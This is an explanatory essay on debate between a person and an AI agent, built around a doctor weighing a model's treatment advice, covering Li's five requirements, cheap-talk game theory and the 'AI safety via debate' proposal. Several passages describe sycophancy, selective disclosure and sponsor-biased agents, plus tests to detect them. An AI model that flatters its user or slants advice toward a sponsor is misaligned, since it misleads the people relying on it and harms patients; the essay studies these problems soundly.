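# Debate between a human and an AI agent: what it needs to improve decisions

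## The five requirements and where they come from

In human-AI debate, a person and an AI agent who hold different views on a decision each give reasons, answer the other's and may change position. In more familiar arrangements, one side has the final say. Either software recommends and a person accepts or overrides, or software acts and a person steps in when something looks wrong. Debate suits decisions on which neither side can safely defer, because each knows something the other does not. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, sets out five requirements for such a debate: a unified goal, justifications that come from each side's own way of thinking, explanation in both directions, clear criteria for the outcome, and learning afterwards. Much of the thinking behind the list goes back to studies of human colleagues that the sociologist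 Kjeld Schmidt and others made around 1990.

Suppose a predictive model recommends treating a patient, but the doctor would wait. The model has learned from the records of far more patients than any doctor sees in a career, while the doctor has examined this patient and knows things that are not in the record. If the doctor simply follows or overrules the model, the decision ignores either the examination or the earlier patients' records. This example is adapted from Collina and colleagues (2024), who study protocols by which two such parties exchange estimates until they agree.

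A predictive model of this kind produces a number but cannot argue for it. An AI agent is software that pursues a task by choosing its own steps, such as looking up a record or running a calculation, and adjusting to the results. Many current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own, so they can reply to a question or an objection in ordinary language. In the doctor's case, an agent could act as an intermediary between the doctor and the predictive model. It could name the entries in the record that raise the estimate, take in the doctor's report that the patient's abdomen is soft, and run the estimate again. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that language models have made collaboration between people and agents more accessible, but they warn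 that fluent conversation does not establish that the two sides understand each other.

### Debate, advice, negotiation and persuasion

In the first case, the model displays its estimate and the doctor accepts or rejects it, which is advice rather than debate. The doctor may think hard about the estimate and even read an explanation of it, but the model receives nothing the doctor knows, and its estimate doesn't change. A debate requires that information pass in both directions and that either side be able to revise its estimate.

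Negotiation also runs in both directions, but it is between parties with different interests who look for terms both can accept. Meeting halfway is often sensible in a negotiation, but much less so for the doctor and the model. If the patient has a bacterial infection, half a course of antibiotics may be worse than either a full course or none, and the fact that both sides compromised is not evidence that their answer is right.

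A persuader has already decided what conclusion the listener should reach, and succeeds when the listener reaches it. An agent could persuade the doctor to treat by mentioning only the laboratory values that favour treatment. Mirsky and colleagues point out that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. In a debate, as the term is used here, the agent would also have to disclose the values that count against treatment, and be open to the conclusion that the doctor was right to wait. Persuasion does occur within debates, but the two differ in what counts as success.

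The word "debate" has a second use in AI research. In a judged debate, two AI debaters argue for opposite answers and a third party, human or AI, picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2018. That judge may start with no view and little knowledge of the subject, whereas the doctor has a view and knows the subject, and no third party decides between the doctor and the model. *Co-Operational And Conflictual Models Of Discussion* (2002), an essay on argument between people, treats every participant in a discussion as both proponent and opponent, and as both player and referee. This double role is uncomfortable for the doctor, who has to weigh the model's case for treatment after just saying that treatment can wait.

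Real disagreements usually mix several kinds of problem. Mirsky and colleagues match the response to the source of the disagreement. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. The doctor and the model could differ in all three ways. Whether the patient has an infection is a question of fact, and another blood test may do more to settle it than argument. Whether to treat now or look again tomorrow is a choice between proposals, and the two can compare reasons for each. But if the model was built to keep beds free while the doctor cares only about this patient, their interests differ, and better reasoning about infection will not reconcile them. Mirsky and colleagues add that people may legitimately rank values differently, so they can disagree without anyone having made an error. For these reasons,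 they object to running every exchange as a fixed number of debate rounds, which provides no principled way to tell when the conversation has achieved its purpose.

### Colleagues who offset each other's biases

*Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990), a report from the Danish national laboratory at Risø, includes the idea that disagreement can be useful at work and that an organisation might arrange for it on purpose. The report draws on years of studies in process plants, repair workshops, libraries, hospitals and factories, and was written to help designers of information systems understand the work in which their systems would be used. According to one part of the report, people cooperate because individuals have limits, and different limits lead to different forms of cooperation.

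In augmentative cooperation, several people take on the same task, or the same type of task, because one person lacks the capacity to do it alone. Lifting a heavy load and performing a concert are examples. Integrative cooperation arises from specialisation. Better tools and training make each worker more effective within a narrower range, and somebody has to combine and schedule the results. A surgeon and an anaesthetist, for instance, depend on each other when they treat the same patient. According to the report, technology tends to reduce augmentative cooperation, because a machine that strengthens one worker removes the need for a second.

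Human-AI debate descends from the third form, which Rasmussen and colleagues call "balance oriented". An organisation assigns more people to a task than it needs, so that their biases offset each other. The extra people bring different strategies and rules of thumb. Each person critically assesses the others' reasoning and corrects for the biases they perceive in it. As a result, the group may reach relatively balanced and objective decisions, even if its individual members are neither balanced nor objective. The report calls this correction "bias discount", a term it borrows from the organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March, who used it in 1963.

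An oncologist who relies on several radiologists may know that one of them tends to see disease on X-rays where there is none. The oncologist then treats that radiologist's findings with appropriate caution.

Some invented numbers show how much the reserve can matter. Say that 200 of every 1,000 patients referred for an X-ray have a tumour. Two radiologists each catch 190 of the 200. The careful one also raises a false alarm on 80 of the 800 healthy patients, and the overreader on 320 of them. When the careful radiologist reports a tumour, the chance that there is one is

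190 / (190 + 80) ≈ 70%.

When the overreader reports a tumour, the chance is

190 / (190 + 320) ≈ 37%.

The two reports use the same words, but the oncologist should treat them quite differently. The oncologist should discount the overreader's reports only when they are of a tumour. When the overreader says that a film is clear, the chance of a missed tumour is 10 in 490, or about 2%, close to the careful radiologist's 10 in 730, or 1.4%. An oncologist who distrusted all the overreader's reports would lose good information.

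The doctor can discount the model in the same way. If the doctor has noticed that the model overstates the danger for patients who take a certain drug, and this patient takes that drug, a recommendation to treat should carry less weight. In principle, an agent could also discount the doctor's judgment if it learned from past decisions that this doctor waits too long with elderly patients.

Bias discount has two limits. It needs a track record, so it works poorly with a new colleague or a model that went into service last week. It also adjusts for the source of a judgement without examining the judgement itself. The oncologist can apply the 37% without asking what the overreader saw on this particular film. If the oncologist does ask, the overreader might point to a shadow near the left lung, and the oncologist may recognise an old scar or see something that everyone else had missed. The discount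 would be the same in both cases. Exchanging reasons about the case can tell them apart, and that is the main thing argument might add to a well-kept record of who tends to be wrong about what.

### How the idea reached machines

The participants in these studies were all human. Researchers on human-machine systems applied the forms of cooperation to pairs in which one partner is a machine. *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation* derives its forms of cooperation from Schmidt's 1991 typology. It argues that deciding whether one partner ranks above the other or beside it is not enough to make a person and a machine cooperate. A separate line of work drew a similar idea from the philosophy of science. Imre Lakatos described how mathematicians improve a proof by trying to refute it, and *Constructive difference and disagreement* (1996) adapts his work to groups of human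 or artificial agents. The agents approve or refute the current solution, and the process should yield more than the sum of their individual skills.

Li attributes three levels to Schmidt, which are augmentative, integrative and "debative". Li cites Schmidt's 1991 chapter, *Cooperative work*, when first naming the levels and again when discussing debate. Between those passages, Li describes the levels more fully but cites a 2010 paper by Zieba and colleagues on human-machine cooperation. The attribution of "debative" to Schmidt therefore rests on Li's authority. The balance-oriented form in the Risø report is the closest match for the idea.

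The meanings of these terms changed between the Risø report and Li's survey. In the Risø report, augmentative cooperation joins people who do the same kind of thing. In Li's survey, it means that one partner makes up for the other's shortcomings, as when a person guides a learning program through an unclear situation. The third form, debate, also changed. The Risø organisation assigns more people than the task needs in advance, so that their biases will offset each other, while Li's debate begins only once a person and an agent already disagree. Li's arrangement takes less effort, but it doesn't help when the doctor and the model agree about a patient and are both wrong.

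Li and Schmidt also differ over goals, the first item on Li's list. Schmidt came to reject the idea that a shared goal defines cooperative work. *Cooperative Work and Coordinative Practices* (Schmidt, 2011) describes two men carrying a heavy table across a room. One wants it by the window. The other may be doing it for a fee or as a favour, and may not care where it goes, yet they must match each other's pace and grip. For Schmidt, this dependence on each other is what makes the work cooperative. The two positions are compatible, since carrying a table and arguing about where it should stand are different activities, and the second may well need more agreement on ends. But a designer cannot derive the requirement of a unified goal directly from Schmidt's later account of cooperation.

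### What the list requires

Li's survey covers collaborative reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and a person takes part, for instance by giving feedback. Li gathered 237 articles from 2011 to 2022 and kept 134. In Li's scheme, a person and an agent debate decisions on which they differ, using their differing knowledge to find the best solution. Li argues that decisions based on knowledge are fragile and open to dispute, and that in a complex and uncertain setting a full debate brings out the advantages and disadvantages of each option. The five requirements are given below in plain words.

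1. A unified goal. Both sides want the same thing from the decision, and achieving it comes before anything else, including winning. The doctor and the model must both be trying to do what is best for the patient. Li's reason is brief: without a unified goal a debate is "meaningless".

2. Justifications from each side's own cognitive model. A cognitive model is the way a side represents a problem and reasons about it: its concepts, causal assumptions and rules of thumb. Each side needs strong reasons for its view, and those reasons should come from its own understanding of the problem. The doctor reasons from symptoms and physiology, the model from patterns across many records. Li gives no separate reason for this item, but it follows from the purpose of the debate, since two sides with the same knowledge and the same way of using it would have little to tell each other.

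3. Explanation in both directions. Each side can communicate its decision and explain it so that the other understands. Li calls communication and interpretability the premises of the debate. Interpretability usually means that people can follow a machine's reasoning; here the machine must be able to follow the doctor's as well.

4. Clear criteria for the outcome. There must be some way to measure what came out of the debate, and Li's reason is that this ensures an optimal result. For the patient the criterion might be survival at thirty days, or recovery without a second admission, and these could favour different decisions.

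5. Learning afterwards. Both sides can adjust their knowledge after the debate, so that they do better in future. The doctor might learn to take a certain laboratory value more seriously, and the model might learn from how this patient fared.

Outside the numbered list, Li adds that both the person and the agent need a high level of expertise in the specific domain. He sets no threshold and does not say what should happen when only one side is expert, or when one is far ahead of the other.

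He also remarks that reinforcement learning systems of this kind were scarcely studied. He was describing the literature up to 2022, before conversational AI agents came into wide use, so the remark may no longer hold. Even so, in 2026 Mirsky and colleagues still name unstructured disagreement as one of five main difficulties in human-agent systems. The only experiment Li describes under the heading of debate is the judged debate of Irving and colleagues, in which no person argues against an agent. Li holds that it meets the requirements, but discusses only the first four, leaving out learning.

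### What kind of claim the list makes

The list is a checklist for designers. Li introduces it with the words "often required", cites earlier work for the five items together, and supports each with a sentence or less. He neither derives them from a theory of how argument improves judgement nor tests them as a set. This is not a serious fault in a broad survey meant to help people design systems, but it leaves the list with little authority of its own. To show that a requirement is necessary, someone would have to remove it, keep the others, and find that decisions got worse.

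The requirements also differ in what they could be necessary for. Explanation seems necessary almost by definition, since an exchange in which neither side can give the other a reason is not a debate. The unified goal is less clear-cut. People with opposed aims argue all the time, and onlookers sometimes learn from it, though Li's word "meaningless" suggests that a unified goal is also necessary by definition. Criteria for the outcome may be needed mainly to find out whether the debates are worth holding, since the doctor and the model could reach the right decision about this patient even if no one could ever confirm it. Learning afterwards cannot improve the decision that has just been made, so if it is a requirement, it can only be necessary for later decisions.

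The five requirements do not cover who decides if the doctor and the model still disagree when the debate ends. Elsewhere in the survey, Li calls protecting people's interests in such cases an ethical problem as well as an engineering one, and assigns it jointly to law, sociology and ethics. In a hospital, the doctor would normally decide and be responsible for the result. The doctor would at least have heard the model's reasons, but whether hearing them improves the final decision is an empirical question.

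## A shared goal

Li's first requirement is a unified goal, which can mean at least three things. A human and an AI agent can have a unified goal in one sense but not in the others.

Two parties have the same preferences if they would rank every possible outcome in the same order. They have the same criterion if they agree on how to score the options in the case before them. For example, a surgeon and a hospital accountant may both judge one operation by thirty-day survival and agree on little else. Two parties share a commitment to finding the right answer if each would rather end the debate with the better-supported answer than with the one they brought to it. Li's "unified goal" could refer to preferences or to a criterion, while the demand that achieving it be the "primary task" comes close to the commitment.

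### Four test cases

A doctor and a patient with advanced cancer are choosing whether to start chemotherapy. Suppose they agree on the facts, which are invented here. With chemotherapy the patient can expect 9 good months and 15 months of feeling ill. Without it, the patient can expect 12 good months and 3 ill ones. If an ill month is worth w good months, the two options score

chemotherapy: 9 + 15w
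no chemotherapy: 12 + 3w

and they tie at w = 0.25. The doctor sets w at 0.6, which gives 18 against 13.8 in favour of chemotherapy. The patient sets it at 0.1, which gives 10.5 against 12.3. Both may be wholly committed to the right answer, and they dispute no fact, yet they disagree. They can still have a useful debate if they first settle that the patient's weight counts, since it is the patient's life. They then have a common criterion without common preferences, and the doctor's medical doubts matter again. If the patient would really have only 10 good months without chemotherapy, the patient's own weight favours having it. The same would be true of an AI agent in the doctor's place.

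In the next case, the commitment is missing because the doctor also wants to have been right. Yesterday the doctor told a colleague that the patient with the suspected infection could wait. The doctor wants the patient to recover and accepts recovery as the criterion. But when an ambiguous blood test comes back, the doctor has a motive to read it as support for waiting, and to tell the agent only about the findings that point the same way.

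An AI trained to please its user is harder to spot. If users rate replies and training rewards high ratings, a model can learn to agree with people, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Such a model will accept the doctor's criterion and can even calculate with it correctly. But because its training rewarded approval, it will tend to give the answer the doctor will approve of when that differs from the one that is best for the patient. The doctor and the AI will look more unified than any other pair because they never disagree.

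Finally, the doctor could instruct an agent to play devil's advocate and argue for treatment whenever the doctor proposes to wait. The agent then argues for treatment whether or not it is the right choice, though the doctor set up the role to help find the right choice. This can work if the doctor remembers that the agent's support for treatment is no evidence about the patient, because the agent would have argued for treatment anyway. Only its specific reasons can be informative, and the doctor has to check them. The agent must also drop the role at some point, or it can never change its position.

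So an agreed criterion can substitute for common preferences, at least for one decision. The commitment is harder to replace, but the example of the devil's advocate suggests that the arrangement could provide it even if some participants don't share it.

### Li's claim as an argument

Li does not spell out why a debate without a unified goal would be "meaningless". The reasoning might run as follows.

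1. The purpose of the debate is to find the best decision.
2. The debate can serve that purpose only if at least one side learns something from what the other says.
3. A listener learns from a statement only if the speaker would have said something else had the facts been different.
4. A speaker whose goal differs from the listener's will say whatever moves the listener in the desired direction, whatever the facts are.

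Together, these premises would imply that without a shared goal neither side learns anything and the debate cannot serve its purpose. The first three are fairly safe to assume. The fourth is true of only some speakers, and a model from economics shows which ones.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed speaker who advises a listener, where the listener's action affects them both. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk: the statements cost nothing to make and the listener cannot check them. In the version that textbooks use, a state of the world θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let θ be how ill the patient is. The agent knows θ, and the doctor does not. The agent sends a message, and the doctor then chooses an intensity of treatment, a. Their losses are

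doctor: (θ − a)²
agent: (θ + b − a)²

The doctor wants the treatment to match the illness. The agent favours treatment that is stronger than that by an amount b, perhaps because the firm that built the agent sells the treatment. The doctor and the agent both know b.

The doctor can't correct for the agent's bias by subtracting b, because the agent will raise its report to make up for it. If b is 0.1, the patient's illness is 0.5, and the doctor believes whatever number the agent reports, the agent does best to report 0.6. If the doctor learns to subtract 0.1, the agent does best to report 0.7, and so on without end. The bias discount of Cyert and March works only when the speaker doesn't adjust to it, as with a radiologist who overreads films and doesn't read them differently once the oncologist starts to discount her readings.

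The way out is to be vague. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium, where each side's behaviour is the best reply to the other's, the speaker divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. The doctor's best response to an interval is its midpoint. An agent whose patient lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two midpoints, since otherwise it would pay to shift the boundary. As Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives, this makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest of N intervals has length L, the intervals fill the range when

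N·L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

L must be positive, so the number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, reaches the same limit with the bias on the listener's side.

When b = 0.1, two messages are possible because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is below 1, but three are not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so the agent can say "mild" for anything below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above it. The doctor responds with 0.15 or 0.65. At the boundary the agent would like treatment of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response. When b = 0.01, the agent has seven messages, with cuts at about 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51 and 0.74. When b = 0.25, even two messages are not possible, and the agent conveys nothing.

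| Agent's bias b | Distinguishable messages | Doctor's expected loss | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.083 | 0% |

The premise that a speaker with a different goal ignores the facts therefore holds only when the goals differ greatly. As goals move apart, the speaker's messages become less detailed long before they become uninformative. Less detail is lost at the low end, where the intervals are shorter, so an agent that leans towards treatment is most informative when it advises little of it. The overreading radiologist's reports of clear films were trustworthy for a similar reason.

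The bias also hurts the agent. Its expected loss is the doctor's plus b², so at b = 0.1 it loses about 0.041 on average. If it could commit to reporting θ exactly, it would lose only 0.01. A person can't easily make such a commitment credible, but a software developer may come closer by fixing one version of a system and letting outsiders test it.

A shared goal is not enough either. Wolitzky notes that every game of this kind also has an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores what is said. With b = 0, the doctor and the agent can tell each other everything, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will.

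### How far the model reaches

The cut-off at 0.25 applies to a single message that always arrives as sent, whereas a debate has many turns. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) examines longer conversations in the same model. In one construction, which Chen and colleagues credit to Krishna and Morgan, the speaker first reveals only whether the state lies in a middle band. If the state lies outside the band, a lottery that neither side controls decides whether the conversation continues. If it continues, the speaker reveals whether the state is low or high. The speaker can convey some information this way for biases up to about 0.354. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) raises the limit to 0.5 by letting some messages go astray, which makes the listener respond less strongly to each one. Chen and colleagues report that from 0.5 upwards, not even a neutral mediator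 can help. More turns therefore allow some communication at larger biases, though the method is rather contrived and the speaker's bias does not change.

People seem to be more forthcoming than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), speakers conveyed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, as the theory implies, but their messages were consistently more informative than its equilibrium allows. Whether an AI agent would be as forthcoming depends on its training, so a designer should not count on it.

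The assumption that the listener cannot check anything matters more. In the hospital, the agent can point to a laboratory value in the record, and the doctor can look it up. Wolitzky separates cheap talk from models in which the speaker holds evidence that exists only if the claim is true. A biased speaker with such evidence can still leave some of it out, but a doctor who knows which tests the hospital ran can ask for the missing results and draw conclusions from a refusal. Where the doctor can easily check the agent's statements, even a large b may do little harm.

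A biased speaker may also be truthful about comparisons. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and cares only about making a sale, and the buyer will take at most one. The value to the buyer of each good, and of buying nothing, is an independent draw between 0 and 1. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller names the better good, the buyer expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and both sides gain. Similarly, a drug firm's agent might give honest advice about which of the firm's two drugs suits the patient, but be useless on whether the patient needs a drug at all.

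This fits Schmidt's description of human work. He saw working groups as coalitions of people with conflicting interests, yet such groups get work done and their members learn from one another. For example, a pharmacist who watches the budget and an oncologist who does not can have a worthwhile argument about a prescription. Schmidt's description is a strong objection to a unified goal in the sense of identical preferences, but a weaker objection to the other two senses, because the pharmacist and the oncologist usually accept some common test of a good prescription.

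### Opposed goals by design

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) goes further, proposing a version of judged debate in which the debaters' goals are exactly opposed. Two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most useful true information. Each agent maximises its own probability of winning, which means minimising the other's.

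In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not list every consideration relevant to the choice, but does not need to, because each debater attacks the other's weakest point. The judge follows that single line of argument to a statement simple enough to assess.

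The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting. They worry that a judge may hold on to a false belief whatever the honest debater says.

They support the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. Some problems are quick to solve. Others may be slow to solve but are quick to check once someone supplies a solution, as with a sudoku. A much larger class, PSPACE, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. One example is working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. A judge who can do only quick calculations can solve the first kind of problem alone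 and the second with the help of one adviser. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE.

For example, Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰, roughly a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks a part, and after thirty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do a little addition and check whether that number is prime, and Alice can win only if her original count was correct. Irving and colleagues say this is an analogy, because real agents do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

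One debate experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that received only six pixels of each image, or four in a harder version. Given random pixels from the digit, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, one agent argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one that it had to name in advance. Both agents had access to the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel to the judge, which then chose between the two claims. Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

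Part of that rise may come from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not name a digit, the judge chose among all ten, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. Accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These figures are more comparable to 59.4% and 48.2%, and they still show a clear gain. However, no agent could misreport a pixel, so this was not cheap talk, and no person took part. Later experiments used people as judges.

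Li reads this experiment as meeting the requirement of a unified goal. This fits the purpose of the game, which is to get the truth to the judge, and the rules even allow both agents to argue for the same answer. The agents also share a criterion, because the same judge applies the same instruction to both. But their preferences are opposed, because if Alice wins with probability p, Bob wins with probability 1 − p. Neither needs any commitment to the truth, and the designers hope the rivalry will bring it out instead. Li also describes the judges as human and the agents as having formed different judgements of the image, but the judge was a program and the experimenters assigned one agent to lie.

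Irving's game therefore shows that a debate may be useful when the debaters want opposite things, which is enough to refute "meaningless" as a general claim about debate. It is much weaker evidence that a person can usefully debate an AI with an opposed goal. Wolitzky's lecture includes the result that cheap talk is worthless when the speaker's and listener's interests are directly opposed. In Irving's game, the two speakers oppose each other and a third party listens, whereas in human-AI debate the doctor is both opponent and listener, and no second agent has a reason to expose what the first one left out.

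### Advisers whose biases cancel

The doctor could consult several agents. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition among advisers with the wrong goals can replace an adviser with the right goal. Each of their advisers tries to influence what the user does, rather than to win a debate.

Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the utility of adviser i. The condition, which they call approximate market alignment, is that there are weights wᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to 1, a constant c and an error ε ≥ 0 such that, for every action and every state,

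| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

In words, some weighted average of the advisers' utilities, shifted up or down by a constant, must match the user's utility to within ε everywhere. No single adviser's utility has to be close to the user's.

In their example, a doctor consults models built by drug companies. Each model favours better treatment, other things being equal, but also favours its own company's drug. Suppose there are two drugs and each company values prescriptions of its own drug at an extra 0.2. The extra averages 0.1 over the two models whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so a shift of −0.1 removes it and makes the match perfect.

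The example depends on the doctor prescribing something. If waiting is also an option, the average extra is 0.1 for either drug and zero for waiting, because both companies would rather sell a drug than not. No constant removes this difference, and the best shift leaves an error of 0.05. Competition cancels biases only where the advisers differ. Adding a third adviser, from an insurer that values waiting at an extra 0.2, would restore the balance by making the average extra about 0.067 for all three options.

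Their simplest theorem also requires that the user's decisions be the same whichever adviser switches to the conversational policy that is best for the user. This holds whenever an adviser with that policy could lead the user to the best action, for instance by disclosing everything it knows. The theorem then guarantees that in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a single perfectly aligned adviser.

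The proof uses the equilibrium condition that no adviser would gain by switching to the fully helpful policy. A switch has the same outcome whichever adviser makes it, so it would not raise the weighted average of the advisers' utilities. That average is within ε of the user's own utility, up to a constant, so the switch would raise the user's utility by at most 2ε. The user is therefore already doing nearly as well as with a fully helpful adviser.

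This strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions: the developers commit to their systems' policies in advance, the user knows those policies and responds to them perfectly, and the developers have reached an equilibrium. In one variant, the user tries every adviser and then works only with the best, and the guarantee holds without the condition about switching. Real doctors and companies may still not closely match any of these games.

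The first result concerned one user. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers many users who want different things, and shows that the outcome depends on whether a provider can treat them differently. Its weaker condition is that each provider's utility splits approximately into a separate part for each user, and that each user's utility is approximately a non-negative combination of the providers' parts for that user. If providers can offer each user a personalised model, every user in every equilibrium does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know. If each provider must offer everyone the same anonymous model, the same condition allows equilibria in which the models reveal essentially nothing, because a provider may withhold information from everyone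 when it dislikes what some users would do with it.

Anonymous models can still serve everyone under the stronger condition that each provider's utility is roughly a non-negative combination of the users' utilities, along with some further assumptions. Even then, one new user with unusual preferences can destroy the guarantee, whereas with personalised models the existing users keep theirs. Personalisation is still an uncomfortable remedy, because a system with enough information about its user to serve that user's goals also has enough to flatter them, and the theorem's guarantee holds only while rival providers compete.

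### Telling whether an AI shares the goal

Asking the agent whether it shares the doctor's goal is of little use, because its answer about b is also cheap talk. An agent that shares the goal would say yes, and so would an agent whose purpose is to sell a drug, since neither is penalized for saying it.

Most of an agent's ordinary record is also uninformative. If the sponsor's drug is the best choice for 80 patients in 100, a loyal agent and one that promotes the sponsor's drug can give the same advice about all 80. Only their advice about the other 20 can distinguish them, so a test has to find or create cases in which the goals diverge. One way is to change a detail that should not affect the advice. Suppose an agent recommends a drug for 70 of 100 patients when the patient records name its sponsor as the manufacturer, and for 55 of the same 100 when they name a rival. Nothing about the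 patients has changed, so the 15 extra recommendations measure a preference for the sponsor that the doctor does not share.

A similar test, which changes the opinion the doctor expresses, can detect an agent that aims to please. This test needs more care, because a doctor's opinion is normally evidence about the patient and should have some influence. The tester could therefore tell the agent that a coin toss decided which opinion the doctor would state. To test whether the agent is committed to the right answer, the doctor can ask it for the best evidence against its recommendation, then search the record for anything stronger.

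Such tests are better at exposing a different goal than at confirming a shared one, because an agent may pass every test of loyalty to a sponsor and still have another bias that nobody thought to test for.

Collina and colleagues' evidence bears on the question indirectly. In one test for the first paper, a language model with a hand-written prompt played the part of the human and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. One hundred rewordings of the prompt played the part of AIs that had tried to copy the human's values and not quite succeeded. The best weighted combination of them matched the "human" substantially better than the best single one did. The finding is the size of the gap, since a combination can always do at least as well as the best single AI by giving it all the weight. The same pattern appeared with real people's answers to opinion surveys. The follow-up treated demographic groups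 as the users. Combinations of language models matched most groups well, and larger combinations did better, but some groups remained harder to match than others.

This is mildly discouraging for the doctor with a single agent, because even the best model was a noticeably worse match than a combination would have been. But the surveys measure whether a model gives the same answers as a person, which is closest to having the same preferences. A model could match the doctor's opinions on every survey question and still back down as soon as the doctor objected. Until there are good tests of whether an agent backs down, the doctor is safer relying on its reasons when they can be confirmed in the record, and should be most careful about its goal when they can't.

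## Independent reasons from different ways of thinking

Li's second requirement, justifications from each side's own cognitive model, is partly about independence, a word with at least three senses here.

Two views are separately formed if each side reached its own before hearing the other's. Two sides have uncorrelated errors if a mistake by one about a patient doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong about that patient. They have distinct reasons if those reasons rest on different evidence or concepts.

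Any one of these senses can hold without the others, though people often confuse them. Suppose the doctor and the agent assess a patient separately, but both rely on a blood test that the laboratory mislabelled. They will make the same mistake for the same reason. Or suppose the doctor relies on the examination and the agent on the records of similar patients. If the patient has a rare disease that resembles a common one in both, the doctor and the agent will both be wrong, even though their reasons are distinct.

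Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. They hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the versions would fail on different inputs. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recount in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 such versions and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for every program, however it was written, just as some patients are probably harder for everyone.

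Forming views separately is the easiest of the three to arrange, since the doctor only has to write down a view before opening the agent's. The order also affects the agent's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first.

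### Information, rules of thumb and representation

The doctor and the agent may disagree because they have different information. The doctor has pressed on the patient's abdomen, and the agent has compared thousands of records. If that is the only reason they disagree, they should nearly agree once they tell each other what they know.

The doctor and the agent may also have the same information but apply different rules of thumb. The doctor might start from the most dangerous disease and try to rule it out, while the agent starts from the most common one and looks for signs against it. More facts about this patient may not remove the difference, but they can test both rules on past patients and count the diseases each rule misses.

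The hardest difference to deal with is in how the human and the AI represent the problem. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes divergence, where two agents judge the same thing differently, from misalignment, where they represent it differently. (In AI research, "misalignment" often refers to an AI's goals, but here it refers only to representations.) Divergence can be as simple as the gap between two probabilities. If Galileo had given a 95% chance that the sun is at the centre of the universe, and the Pope 5%, they would have diverged by 90 percentage points. Misalignment can exist with almost no divergence. Early sun-centred and earth-centred models predicted similar positions for the planets, so two astronomers could agree on the date of an eclipse while holding quite different models of the universe.

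When two sides have misaligned representations, giving them the same data, which is the usual remedy for divergence, can make them diverge further. For example, astronomers who put the earth at the centre and those who put the sun there both saw support for their view in the fact that the stars look the same size all year. The first group reasoned that the earth was always equally far from the stars, and the second that the stars were too distant for the earth's movement to make a visible difference.

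In an invented case, a patient has had signs of appendicitis for two days, and the doctor and the agent both put the chance that she needs an urgent operation at 50%. Then her pain suddenly eases. The agent represents the illness as a scale from mild to severe, and judges relief to be three times as likely in a patient who does not need the operation as in one who does. Its estimate falls to 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. The doctor represents the illness as a series of stages, and knows that pain can ease for a while after an appendix bursts. The doctor judges relief at this point to be twice as likely in a patient who does need the operation, so the doctor's estimate rises to 2/(2 + 1) = 67%. The same new fact has moved their estimates 42 percentage points apart.

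Another report of reduced pain would push the doctor and the agent further apart. The doctor needs to explain the stages so that the agent can search the records for burst appendixes and check whether relief came first. In the journal version, *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2024), Oktar and colleagues argue that strategies for resolving conflict may fail, or even backfire, if they ignore misalignment.

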